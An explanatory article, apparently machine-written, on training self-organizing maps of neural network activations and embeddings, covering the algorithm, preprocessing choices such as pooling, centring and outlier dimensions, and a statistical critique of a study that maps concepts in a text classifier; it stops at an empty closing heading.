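# Self-organizing maps of neural network activations and embeddings: what they can and cannot reveal

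## What is a self-organizing map, and how is it trained?

A self-organizing map (SOM), or Kohonen map, is a flat grid of units fitted to a set of data so that neighbouring units represent similar data. People use it to visualise items that each consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each item gets a place on the grid, and similar items tend to be close together. Teuvo Kohonen introduced the method in *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps* (1982), and people have since used it in industrial process control, finance, bioinformatics and the sorting of huge document collections. Some researchers also fit maps to activity recorded inside trained artificial neural networks, looking for signs of how the networks organise images or words. What a map can reveal depends on the data and on how the map is fitted.

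### Layers, activation vectors and embeddings

A neural network consists of many simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a set of numbers, combines them using a rule adjusted during training, and outputs one number, its activation. The neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer processes the raw input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and each later layer processes the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer's outputs are the network's result.

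An activation vector is the list of numbers that the neurons in one layer of a network produce for a single input, such as a photograph. A layer of 4,096 neurons, a common width, produces 4,096 numbers. These can serve as coordinates, so each photograph becomes a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and ten thousand photographs become a cloud of ten thousand points. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, just as it is in two dimensions. Photographs that produce similar activity in the layer lie close together.

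An embedding is a vector that a network assigns to a word, text or image, usually so that similar items get similar vectors. It is often the activation vector of a late layer, but many word embeddings come from a table of vectors learned during training. A self-organizing map is trained the same way on both, since it only requires a set of vectors of equal length.

Nobody can directly view a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions. A flat plot shows only two neurons at a time, and 4,096 neurons form 8,386,560 pairs, so viewing every plot at one per second would take 97 days. Any single plot could also mislead. Two points that agree exactly on the two plotted neurons and differ by 0.1 on each of the other 4,094 would coincide in the plot, even though they are 6.4 apart in the full space.

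Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, warns that raw pixels usually make poor inputs to a map. If a dog in a photograph moves slightly to the left or the light dims, many pixels change although the dog is the same. Kohonen recommends features that stay as constant as possible under such changes, and lists Fourier transforms, wavelets and colour spectra as candidates. Training an image network for its task also produces features of roughly this kind, which is much of the reason to map its activation vectors instead of the photographs themselves.

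### Where the method came from

Kohonen started from the way the brain is organized. In the parts of the cortex that handle hearing, cells that respond to similar pitches lie near each other, forming a sort of map of pitch. During the 1970s several theorists built simulated networks in which this kind of order arose from the input alone. Kohonen recalls in the 2013 paper that their maps were ordered only in small patches, with random jumps from one patch to the next. The 1982 method could produce order across the whole map.

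In one simple simulation from 1982, a row of units became ordered by frequency, although nothing in the set-up specified which frequencies belonged next to each other. Kohonen put ten units in a row and connected each to five resonators, picked at random from a set of twenty with random tunings. He then fed the row pure tones of random frequency. After 2,000 steps, the frequency to which each unit responded most strongly rose along the row from 0.55 to 0.98, except at the last unit, where it was 0.83. In a second run of 3,500 steps, it fell along the row from 0.99 to 0.59.

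Nothing in the training specified which end was which either, and the two runs came out in opposite directions. A square grid has eight equally good versions of the same map, counting rotations and mirror images. A SOM's information lies only in what is next to what, so a position such as "top left" means nothing by itself.

The rule in that first paper differs from the one in most textbooks. Kohonen chose the unit whose weights had the largest dot product with the input. He then updated the weights of that unit and its eight immediate neighbours by the same rule, and rescaled them to a fixed length. The step size shrank over time, but the neighbourhood stayed the same size. When Kohonen added a second ring of sixteen units, updated at a quarter of the strength, the map ordered itself faster and more reliably, though the end result was perhaps not as good. The later standard form avoids this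 trade-off by starting with a wide neighbourhood and narrowing it during training.

### The algorithm, step by step

Each map unit has a fixed position on the grid and a codebook vector, which is its position in the same high-dimensional space as the data. Training adjusts only the codebook vector. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, each codebook vector contains 4,096 numbers.

1. **Initialisation.** Give every map unit a starting codebook vector. Random values work. A better start, according to Kohonen's 2013 paper, is to find the two directions in which the data vary most (the first two principal components) and lay the grid out flat in the plane that they span. This can speed up the training by orders of magnitude.
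2. **Finding the best matching unit.** Take one input vector x and compute its distance to every codebook vector. The map unit with the smallest distance is the best matching unit (BMU).
3. **Update.** Move the codebook vectors towards x. The BMU moves most, and other units move less the further they are from the BMU on the grid.
4. **Repeat** with another input, many thousands of times, while the size of the steps and the width of the neighbourhood both shrink.

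The update in step 3 has this form for a unit with codebook vector w:

w(t+1) = w(t) + a(t) h(t) (x − w(t))

Here t counts the steps. The bracket is the arrow from the codebook vector to the input, and a(t)h(t) is the fraction of that arrow that the unit travels. The learning rate a(t) is the same for all units. The neighbourhood function h(t) differs from unit to unit, and the usual choice is a Gaussian, the bell curve:

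h(t) = exp(−d² / (2r(t)²))

where d is the distance between the unit and the BMU *on the grid* and r(t) is the current radius. For the BMU itself d is 0, so h is 1. How far apart the two codebook vectors lie in the data space plays no part in h at all. Two units that are neighbours on the grid get similar pushes even when their codebook vectors are still far apart, and after enough pushes they no longer are.

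Kohonen suggests starting the radius at about half the grid's diameter and shrinking it to a fraction of that over about 1,000 steps. The rough layout forms in this phase, and fine adjustment then takes perhaps ten times as many steps. The exact schedule is supposed not to matter much. *torchsom* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library of that name that offers several schedules. If the radius starts at 10 and must end at 1, then halfway through training it is 5.5 under the library's linear schedule and 1.8 under its inverse schedule, so the inverse schedule leaves far more of the training for local detail.

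### One update by hand

In this example, the map has three units in a row, and the data have two dimensions. The codebook vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The input is (2, 1), the learning rate is 0.5 and the radius is 1.

The distances from the input to the three codebook vectors are 2.24, 1.41 and 1. The third unit is closest, so it is the BMU. On the grid, the units are 2, 1 and 0 places away from it, which gives h values of exp(−2) = 0.135, exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and 1. Multiplying these by the learning rate gives the fraction of the way each codebook vector moves toward the input, which is 0.068, 0.303 and 0.5 respectively.

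The third unit moves half of the way from (2, 0) to the input at (2, 1) and ends at (2, 0.5). The second moves 30% of the way from (1, 0) to the input and ends at about (1.30, 0.30). The first moves about 7% of the way from (0, 0) and ends at about (0.14, 0.07), so the row now bends towards the input.

The same input has quite different effects at other radii:

| Radius | First unit | Second unit | Third unit (BMU) |
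|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.40) | (1.47, 0.47) | (2, 0.50) |
| 1 | (0.14, 0.07) | (1.30, 0.30) | (2, 0.50) |
| 0.5 | (0.00, 0.00) | (1.07, 0.07) | (2, 0.50) |
| No neighbourhood term | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0.50) |

At radius 3, the whole row moves almost as a block, which is how early training establishes the large-scale layout. At radius 0.5, the BMU moves nearly alone.

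### What is left without the neighbourhood: k-means

In the last row of the table, only the third unit moves, and the grid no longer affects the calculation. Randomly shuffling the units' positions on the grid would not change how the codebook vectors develop.

K-means clustering looks for k centres such that every data point is close to one of them. Its online version takes one point at a time and moves the nearest centre a little towards it. In *Limitations of self-organizing maps for vector quantization and multidimensional scaling*, Flexer compares the two update rules and notes that a SOM becomes online k-means once the neighbourhood shrinks to zero. A SOM is thus k-means with the added constraint that neighbouring centres on the grid must stay fairly close to each other in the data.

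The constraint has a price. It pulls codebook vectors away from the true centres of the clusters, and Flexer found larger errors when the neighbourhood stayed above zero until the end of training. For this reason Flexer ran the last 10,000 updates with a radius of zero, citing advice in Kohonen's 1995 book. By 2013 Kohonen was warning against precisely that: the final radius should stay above about half the spacing of the grid, because otherwise the process loses its power to order the map. Both pieces of advice make sense for different purposes. Someone who wants accurate cluster centres should let the radius go to zero, or just use k-means. Someone who wants to read the map as a map should not. (K-means also has a definite quantity that it minimises, which the original SOM rule lacks.)

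Many maps are trained with a batch version of the algorithm, the only version Kohonen recommends for practical work. It first finds the BMU of every input while keeping all codebook vectors fixed. Then it replaces each codebook vector with a weighted average of the inputs, giving more weight to inputs whose BMUs are closer to that vector's unit on the grid. The map usually stops changing after a few rounds or a few dozen. The batch version has no learning rate to choose and is about ten times faster. If each unit averages only the inputs for which it is the BMU, the batch SOM is ordinary k-means.

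### Reading the map: three displays

After training, each input is assigned to the grid position of its BMU. The pictures in published studies come from colouring the grid. The three standard ways of colouring it show different things, and the three-unit map from above (after its one update at radius 1) can illustrate them.

A **hit map** shows how many inputs have each map unit as their BMU. With the single input of the example, the counts are 0, 0 and 1. Stronger colour means a higher count, and a blank unit is the BMU of no input. Researchers often draw a separate hit map for each class of input. Kohonen's 2013 paper does this for about 4,000 Reuters news articles in four subject classes, using a map of 2,000 units. Each input is a list of 1,960 weighted word counts from one article. The four classes occupy largely separate regions, although training did not use the class labels. A hit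 map needs enough data. Kohonen's very rough rule is an average of 50 inputs per map unit, and the Reuters map had about two.

A **U-matrix** (unified distance matrix) shows how far apart neighbouring units are in the data space. Alfred Ultsch and Peter Siemon published it in 1990, according to Vienna University of Technology's *SOM Visualisations available in the Java SOMToolbox*. In the example, the first and second codebook vectors are 1.19 apart and the second and third are 0.72 apart, though both pairs are adjacent on the grid. Some programs draw these distances as extra cells between the units. Others give each unit the average distance to its neighbours, which here would be 1.19, 0.96 and 0.72.

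In Kohonen's grey shading, white means a small distance and black a large one. A pale area with a dark border may therefore be a cluster, because the units inside it represent similar data and differ sharply from those outside. On a map of 3,661 DNA sequences that ancient viruses left behind in the human genome, the darkest borders separate three major groups, and fainter ones separate the families within them. Hamel and Brown (2011) call the U-matrix the de facto standard for interpreting SOMs, but add that clusters can be hard to see in it when the problem is large and high-dimensional, as problems involving neural network activations tend to be.

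A **component plane** shows one coordinate of the codebook vectors across the grid. In the example, the values are 0.14, 1.30, 2.00 for the first coordinate and 0.07, 0.30, 0.50 for the second. The Aalto University page *Component plane representation* uses dark for relatively low values and white for relatively high ones, whereas dark meant *large* in the U-matrix. Many programs use their own colour scales, so it helps to check the legend before trusting any ridge or hot spot.

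When two component planes look alike, the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, as they do here. On a map of activation vectors, each coordinate belongs to one neuron, so its component plane shows where on the map that neuron is active. A layer of 4,096 neurons therefore has 4,096 component planes. Nobody prints them all, so when a study shows six, it helps to know how the researchers chose them.

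### Where the method stands now

Kohonen's group had counted 7,768 scientific publications on the SOM by the end of 2005, and put the number above 10,000 by the time of the 2013 paper. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion, 2025) reviews the past decade and finds the method still widely used across many fields, with recent examples from debt crises to sentiment in text. Most of the new work it describes consists of variants, such as grids that grow, other distance measures, ways to handle missing or categorical data, and special hardware. It also describes the algorithm as computationally intensive, and the tuning of its settings as crucial yet underexplored. One study in the survey got better maps from a constant neighbourhood than from a Gaussian one.

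Training time is less of an obstacle than it was. Berthier and colleagues built torchsom on PyTorch, which researchers also use to build many of the neural networks they study, and compared its speed with that of older programs on artificial data. For 16,000 points with 300 coordinates each, on a grid of 25 by 15 units, the popular library MiniSom took 900 seconds in its standard mode and 276 in an accelerated one. Torchsom took 23 seconds on the same processor and 13 on a graphics card.

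The programs in the same test also produced different maps, which matters more to a reader of maps than their speed. With the same grid, kind of initialisation, neighbourhood function and number of iterations, the share of inputs whose two closest map units were not neighbours on the grid was 76% for standard MiniSom, 31% for its accelerated mode and 6% for torchsom. These figures come from torchsom's own developers and from data with simple round clusters. Still, the choice of software can change the map, so a study that reports only its settings is leaving out relevant information.

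## How does a network's activity become a map, and which choices change the picture?

Besides choosing the software, a researcher making a map has to decide in advance what goes on the grid, which numbers describe each item, and how to measure the distance between two sets of numbers. Most of these decisions can change which items end up as neighbours.

### Rows, columns and stored vectors

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a researcher records their activations for four photographs:

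| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog in fog | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Car in fog | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The researcher can feed the SOM the rows to map which photographs produce similar activity in the layer, or the columns to map which neurons respond to the same photographs. When the SOM is given the columns, each neuron is a point with four coordinates. Neuron B would probably land between the other two, since it is 5.8 away from each of them and they are 11.7 apart.

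Both maps use the same twelve numbers, but neither can replace the other. A cluster of dog photographs doesn't imply a cluster of dog neurons, because a layer can distinguish dogs through a pattern of small differences across all its neurons. The map of neurons also depends heavily on the choice of photographs. If the researcher had used only the two dog photographs, neurons A and B would have the columns (8, 2) and (4, 1), which differ only in strength, and neuron C would have only zeros.

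Word embeddings stored in a table can be mapped without running any input through a network. Word2Vec, an older model of this kind, gives the word "bank" a single vector, so the word has one place on the map. In a modern language model, the activation vector for "bank" changes with the sentence, so the word can appear in several places.

### Layer and pooling

The same inputs can be far apart in one layer and close together in another. *TokDrift* (2025) compares the activity of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen language model on computer code before and after small changes to the code's naming or spacing. The similarity between the two versions starts near zero at the first layer, rises in the middle layers and drops again at the last. A map of the first layer would scatter pairs that a map of a middle layer would put side by side, so a claim that the network groups certain inputs needs to specify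 the layer.

Many layers also produce more than one vector per input, and the researcher has to combine them into one, which is called pooling. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each filter responds to one pattern at every position in the image. A layer with 512 filters and 7 by 7 positions gives 25,088 numbers. Keeping them all preserves where each pattern appeared. Taking each filter's average or maximum over the positions leaves 512 numbers and discards the location.

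Suppose a filter with four positions responds (8, 0, 0, 0) to one photograph, (0, 0, 0, 8) to a second and (2, 2, 2, 2) to a third. If all four positions are kept, the Euclidean distance between the first two photographs is 11.3. Averaging over the positions gives 2 for all three photographs, so they become indistinguishable. Taking the maximum gives 8, 8 and 2, which separates only the third from the others.

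Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own vector in every layer. *LinguaMap* (2026) averages these vectors over the whole prompt, whereas *TokDrift* uses only the last token of each changed passage. The choice can matter enormously. For ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text, *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the final states. Averaging over tokens in the same model gives 0.453. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

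Averaging activations over all of a text's tokens can make the map sort texts mostly by length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that a handful of coordinates in trained transformers, the design behind most current language models, reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a single token position. Their values hardly change with the input. One such activation of 8,000 adds 400 to the average of a 20-token text, but only 40 to that of a 200-token text, so it contributes 360 to the distance between them. If 1,500 other coordinates differ by 1 each between the two texts, together they contribute a Euclidean distance of only 39. Leaving the odd token out of the average avoids this particular problem.

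Text length can also affect embeddings in other ways. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) finds that length has a large effect even in BGE, an encoder built for comparing sentences, and recommends comparing texts only within bands of similar length.

### What a shared mean does

Activation vectors often have a large part in common, whatever the input. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by both vectors' lengths. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

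Suppose two vectors share a common part of length 10, and each also has its own part of length 1, perpendicular to the common part and to the other vector's own part. Their dot product is 10 × 10 = 100, since the perpendicular parts contribute nothing, and each vector has length √(100 + 1) = √101. Their cosine similarity is therefore 100/101 ≈ 0.990, and their cosine distance is about 0.01. Without the common part, the dot product is 0 and the cosine distance is 1. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance is √2 ≈ 1.41 in both cases.

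Centring subtracts the average vector from every vector, which removes the common part. This makes no difference to a Euclidean SOM, provided the starting codebook vectors are shifted with the data, but it can change which vectors are neighbours under cosine distance. Suppose a third vector's own part points the same way as the first's but has length 3. Before centring, the cosine distance between the first and third vectors is 0.018, larger than the 0.01 between the first and second. After centring, the first and third are 0 apart, and the first and second are 1 apart.

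Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a vector's distance from the average is meaningful. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* warns against centring vectors and then rescaling them to equal length when the groups being compared differ in their distance from the average. In one collection of stories, doing so reversed a real effect.

Shared parts of this kind are common:

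- Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, computed k-means centres, which closely resemble codebook vectors, for a small language model and for the vision model DINOv2. The average cosine similarity between centres was 0.36 and 0.30. After centring it was practically zero in both.
- Random pairs of recordings in a speech-emotion model score between 0.92 and 0.98 before centring, according to *The False Resonance* (2026).
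- Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, studied 38 text-embedding models. In the five they examined most closely, the embeddings have length 1 and their average has a length between 0.19 and 0.85. The average similarity of random pairs is the square of that length, so it runs from 0.04 to 0.72.

A quick check is to divide the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, which is the mean-norm ratio in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026). The ratio would be about 0.995 for many vectors built like the pair above, and near zero for vectors spread evenly in all directions.

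Still, a high average similarity doesn't by itself ruin a map, because the BMU depends only on which codebook vector is nearest, not on how small the distances are. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested 21 language models in which random pairs had similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers of interest. They scored how much different languages mix among each token's five nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) relates language models' word associations to similarities between their hidden states. Centring made a small difference there too, raising the variance explained at the best layer from 66.5% to 69.1%.

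### A few very large dimensions

A neuron with a large but constant activation only adds to the shared mean, but one whose large activation also varies can determine which inputs count as similar. Suppose 4,095 neurons vary with a standard deviation of 1 and one varies with a standard deviation of 100. That one neuron then supplies on average 71% of the squared Euclidean distance between two inputs, and centring does not change this share.

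Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such "rogue dimensions" in all four transformers they tested. In one late layer of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. When they removed one dimension from a late layer of BERT and recomputed the similarities, the new values explained under 5% of the variation in the old ones, so the pairs that looked alike had almost completely changed. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance. Word2Vec and GloVe, which store one vector per word, had no such dimension.

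A map dominated by these dimensions could easily mislead, because they affect the distances much more than they affect the network's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero, the models' predictions barely changed. The dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, whereas most people want the map to show meaning.

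Newer models differ widely in how large their activations get. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts. They called an activation massive if it exceeded 100 and was also more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. Gemma 3 27B reached 696,320 where the median was 31, while the Qwen3.5 models stayed below 1,000. A model's size was a poor predictor of its largest activation. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, peaked 14 to 23 times lower than comparable ordinary models.

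Large activations also concentrate the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two principal components account for 50% to 90% of it in layers with huge activations, while models without such peaks need hundreds. In the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, Holmström and colleagues found layers where two components held 98%. They trained simple classifiers to recognise which of ten languages a token came from. In such layers, the classifiers did no better than chance on the dominant components but reached 96% to 99% accuracy on everything else. A SOM initialised on the plane of the first two components would therefore start with no usable information about language. It might recover during training, since neighbours in the full space still carried information, but a flat PCA plot could not.

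The usual remedy is to standardise each neuron's activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that every neuron varies equally. Kohonen recommends equalising the scales of variables in general. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising brought similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity in nearly all layers, whereas subtracting only the mean failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

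Brzozowski and Chung object that the axes of a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds, are arbitrary, so geometry gives no reason to rescale along them. They are right in principle, but the outliers sit on individual axes, which suggests that training makes some axes special. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers switched to a different optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) to avoid the usual outliers, and succeeded.

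Standardising has a drawback too, because it gives a neuron whose activity is only noise as much weight as the most informative one. Whitening goes further by making all *principal components* vary equally, and it lowered the benchmark scores of all five text-embedding models that Ren and colleagues tried it on, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Removing only the shared direction changed the scores by between −0.05 and +0.69 points. It makes sense to check first whether a few neurons supply most of the variance, and to standardise if they do.

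### Euclidean or cosine distance

In the table of photographs, the Euclidean distance is 2.8 between the two foggy pictures and 6.7 between the dog and the foggy dog, so a Euclidean map would tend to put the foggy pictures together. The cosine distance is 0 between the two dog pictures and 0.8 between the two foggy ones, so a cosine map would put the dogs together. Cosine distance ignores the overall strength of a response, which helps if strength reflects only lighting but hurts if it reflects something like how clearly the network recognised an object.

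The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance often makes little difference. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. Kohonen calls the difference between the resulting maps insignificant when the vectors have many dimensions and equal lengths. The codebook vectors need equal lengths too, so the cosine version of the algorithm rescales them after every round.

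### The size, edges and start of the grid

A grid of 25 units can separate at most 25 groups. The website of Databionic ESOM, a program for large maps, describes small SOMs as almost identical to k-means and advises using at least a few thousand units. Kohonen says typical grids have a few dozen to a few hundred units, and recommends finding the size by trial and error. The amount of data also limits the grid size. By Kohonen's rough guideline of 50 inputs per unit, 10,000 photographs support about 200 units.

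A single consumer graphics card can now train a very large map. *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (2026) describes one of medical literature with 1.05 million units. Larger grids can also score better. *Asynchronously Trained Distributed Topographic Maps* (2023) tests a variant of the SOM and reports that increasing the grid from 100 to 6,400 units reduced both the quantization error (the average distance from an input to its BMU's codebook vector) and the topographic error (the share of inputs whose two closest units are not neighbours). So comparing two layers is fair only if both maps have the same number of units.

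Units at the edge have fewer neighbours, and their codebook vectors are less regularly spaced. On a 10 by 10 grid, this affects 36 of the 100 units. Some researchers therefore join opposite edges to form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Opposite corners of the 10 by 10 grid are 12.7 steps apart with open edges and 1.4 on the torus. A torus map has to be cut somewhere to be printed, so a cluster that appears at both the left and right margins may be a single cluster. Kohonen considers the torus most suitable for cyclic data, and notes that spacing remains irregular near extreme data points even without edges.

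The units' starting positions can affect the final map as well as the training time. Akinduko and Mirkes (2012), in *Initialization of Self-Organizing Maps*, compared a start along the first principal component with 100 random starts, using a row of units and two-dimensional data. They judged each finished row by how much of the variance it left unexplained, with less being better. With 50 units, every random start did better than the principal-component start on a horseshoe shape, but only 1% did on a clean spiral. Adding noise to the spiral raised that to 84%. These toy data don't support a rule that one start is always best. With the batch algorithm, a principal-component start gives the same map every time, which makes a study easier to repeat but doesn't show that the layout is right.

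### Networks trained together with a map

In the methods described so far, the network is trained before the map is fitted, so bad choices can distort the map but not the network. Some researchers train the two together, and the map then influences the vectors it displays.

Pesteie, Abolmaesumi and Rohling (2018), in *Deep Neural Maps*, combined a 20 by 30 SOM with an autoencoder, which compresses each image (here to 100 numbers) and then reconstructs it. After training each part separately, they alternated between updating the codebook vectors and adjusting the network so that each embedding belonged more firmly to particular map units. For both handwritten digits and photographed objects, different classes ended up in separate regions of the map. Since the second step makes the assignments firmer, a reader can't tell from the map how separate the classes would have been in an ordinary autoencoder.

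The more recent *Simple Self-Organizing Map with Vision Transformers* (Luo and Yuan, 2025) introduces ViT-SOM, a system built from a transformer for images. Training minimises the network's usual error plus a small multiple (0.005 or 0.01) of a map error, which measures the cosine distance from embeddings to codebook vectors near their BMU. Purity is the share of inputs that belong to the majority class of their cluster. On handwritten digits, it was 0.71 for a plain SOM of 24 by 24 units and 0.94 for ViT-SOM with the same grid. In a separate test on 100 classes of small photographs, adding the map error raised accuracy from 60.4% to 68.3%, so the map changed what the network learned even at that small weight. Luo and Yuan also found ambiguous 8s stranded among the 3s and 5s, which they attribute to the rigid grid and its starting positions.

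Other networks have no separate map because their neurons already lie on a sheet. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, trained such a network, All-TNN, to recognise 565 categories of objects, with a penalty whenever neighbouring neurons had dissimilar incoming weights. In the last layer, smooth regions formed that responded to faces, places or tools. Control networks without the penalty learned the same task, but their neurons with these preferences were scattered. All-TNN had no such regions before training, so the regions needed both the task and the penalty.

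## What have maps of hidden layers shown about concepts and classes?

Researchers can check where inputs from a named category, such as photographs of dogs or biographies of French painters, land on a map of a hidden layer. If the layer responds differently to French painters than to painters in general, the French painters should occupy different units on the map. Two detailed studies of this kind, published between 2022 and 2024, examined a small recurrent text classifier and several convolutional image networks. These designs were already dated by then, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

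### Painters, museums and one map per layer

A network trained for one task may also represent concepts that are not in its training labels. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (d'Aquin, 2023) looked for such concepts by fitting a separate map to each layer of a network. Earlier researchers had searched for single neurons that respond to a texture or an object. D'Aquin expected an abstract concept such as "realist painter" to involve many neurons, which is a reason to map whole activation vectors.

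The network takes a painter's short biography from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and predicts whether any major museum shows the painter's work. Only 2,416 of about 23,800 painters had a painting in a major museum, so d'Aquin trained the network on those and an equal number of others picked at random. It has an embedding layer, a recurrent layer that processes the text word by word, and a fully connected layer just before the output. It classified 72.6% of the painters held back for testing correctly, where guessing would give 50%. That is not very good, but d'Aquin wanted to know what the network had learned about painters. A weak network may, however, rely on cruder cues than a strong one.

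Each map had 15 by 15 units. D'Aquin averaged the activations over the words of each biography, used cosine distance, and chose a "Mexican hat" neighbourhood function, which pulls units near the best-matching unit towards the input and pushes somewhat more distant units away from it. D'Aquin then kept the map fixed and compared a reference hit map of all the data with a hit map of only the painters belonging to one concept.

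The hit maps of museum painters and other painters looked clearly different in the fully connected layer, but not in the two earlier layers. The 151 French painters were scattered over the grid in every layer, but in the fully connected layer many of the darker units were in the lower right corner. D'Aquin took this as a possible sign that this layer represents the concept more strongly.

Such patches are hard to judge by eye when there are fewer inputs than units, because random placement also looks patchy. If 151 painters were placed at random on 225 equally likely units, about 115 units would stay blank, 77 would get one painter and 33 would get two or more.

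### Four scores for a concept

D'Aquin therefore tried four ways to turn a concept's hit map into a number. Suppose a map has four units with 25 inputs on each. Of those 100 inputs, 20 belong to a concept, with 0, 0, 5 and 15 of them on the four units.

- Inverse entropy is high when the concept's inputs crowd onto few units. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the concept's inputs on each unit. The shares 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.56, and the inverse is 1.78.
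- The maximum F-measure treats each unit as a detector of the concept. The fourth unit catches 15 of the concept's 20 inputs (75%), and 15 of the unit's own 25 inputs belong to the concept (60%). The harmonic mean of the two is 0.67, the best result of any unit here.
- The cosine distance between the concept's hit map and the reference map, each written as a list of frequencies, is 0.37.
- Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ p ln(p/q), where q is the share of *all* inputs on the unit. Here it is 0.25 × ln 1 + 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.82. It is zero when the concept's inputs are spread exactly like everything else.

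Nobody knows the true degree to which a layer represents a concept, so d'Aquin had no known values against which to check the four scores. He assumed that the two classes the network has to tell apart should be better represented closer to the output. Most of the scores rose towards the output, but only relative entropy was consistent for both classes. It also ranged from 0.039 to 0.52, a convenient spread for comparisons, so d'Aquin used it for the rest of the study.

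This is a sensible way to pick a score. But relative entropy was chosen partly because it rises towards the output, so that rise can't also count as an independent finding about the network.

None of the four scores uses the grid, so shuffling the positions of the 225 units would leave every score unchanged. A concept whose inputs are concentrated in one corner gets the same relative entropy as one with the same counts scattered across the map. The scores would work just as well on 225 k-means clusters, and the map's layout matters only for the pictures. D'Aquin used MiniSom, the library whose standard mode produced badly ordered maps in the speed test by torchsom's developers. Bad ordering would spoil the pictures without directly changing the scores.

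### What a random group would score

A more serious problem with relative entropy is that small groups get high scores just for being small. If a "concept" contains a single painter, all of its inputs fall on one unit, so p is 1 there. If the whole data set uses the 225 units evenly, the score is ln 225 = 5.4, ten times the highest score of the museum classes, even though the inputs have nothing in common except the painter.

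The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Pick n inputs at random from the whole data set. The group's share p on a unit will differ from the overall share q by chance, and the average squared difference is q(1 − q)/n. When the differences are small, relative entropy is approximately

½ Σ (p − q)² / q

Putting in the average squared difference turns each term into (1 − q)/n. There are K units and their shares q sum to 1, so the total comes to

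(K − 1) / (2n)

The result is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. On a map of 225 units, a random group of 151 painters should score about 0.74 and a random group of 2,416 about 0.05.

Statisticians have known this expression since the 1950s as the Miller–Madow correction. A small sample looks less varied than its source, so its entropy is too low on average, and for a random group that average shortfall is exactly the expected relative entropy. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, checked how this bias had affected two published studies of language. One had measured how strongly a noun's grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives people use for it. A better estimator cut the measured effect by nearly half, although it stayed statistically significant in five of the seven languages tested. So the effect was real but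 overestimated, which may well be true of some of the painter concepts too.

The approximation assumes many inputs per unit, and 151 painters on 225 units average two thirds of a painter each. For groups this small it is better to use a bound that holds at any size: the expected score is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/n). Both *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) and *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) use this expression to limit the bias of the plain entropy estimate. When all units are equally likely, the expected score can also be calculated exactly:

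| Size of random group | (K − 1)/(2n) | Exact average, units equally likely | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.60 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 3.73 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 151 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 2,416 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

For the French painters, the simple formula gives a value that is slightly too low. For a group of 20, it gives more than twice the correct value, which exceeds 5.4, the largest possible score on an evenly used map. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* concludes that the plain estimate becomes reliable only when the inputs greatly outnumber the units.

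Real hit maps are uneven, which lowers the chance level by an amount the formula does not account for. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) rejects the correction as too crude because it depends only on how many bins are in use, not how evenly the sample fills them. In the extreme case where the painters share only 113 of the 225 units, the formula gives 0.37 for a group of 151, half the original figure.

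No formula gives the relative entropy the French painters should score by chance, but random groups can provide an estimate. One could draw 1,000 random groups of 151 painters, place each on the same map, and compute its relative entropy. The map needs no retraining, and the comparison accounts for uneven units and small samples because they affect the random groups too. If the French painters score higher than, say, 990 of the random groups, their pattern is probably not an accident of sampling. A stricter version would draw random painters whose biographies are similar in length to those of the French painters, because averaging over words can make length affect where a painter lands on the map. D'Aquin reports neither baseline.

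### What is left of the painter results

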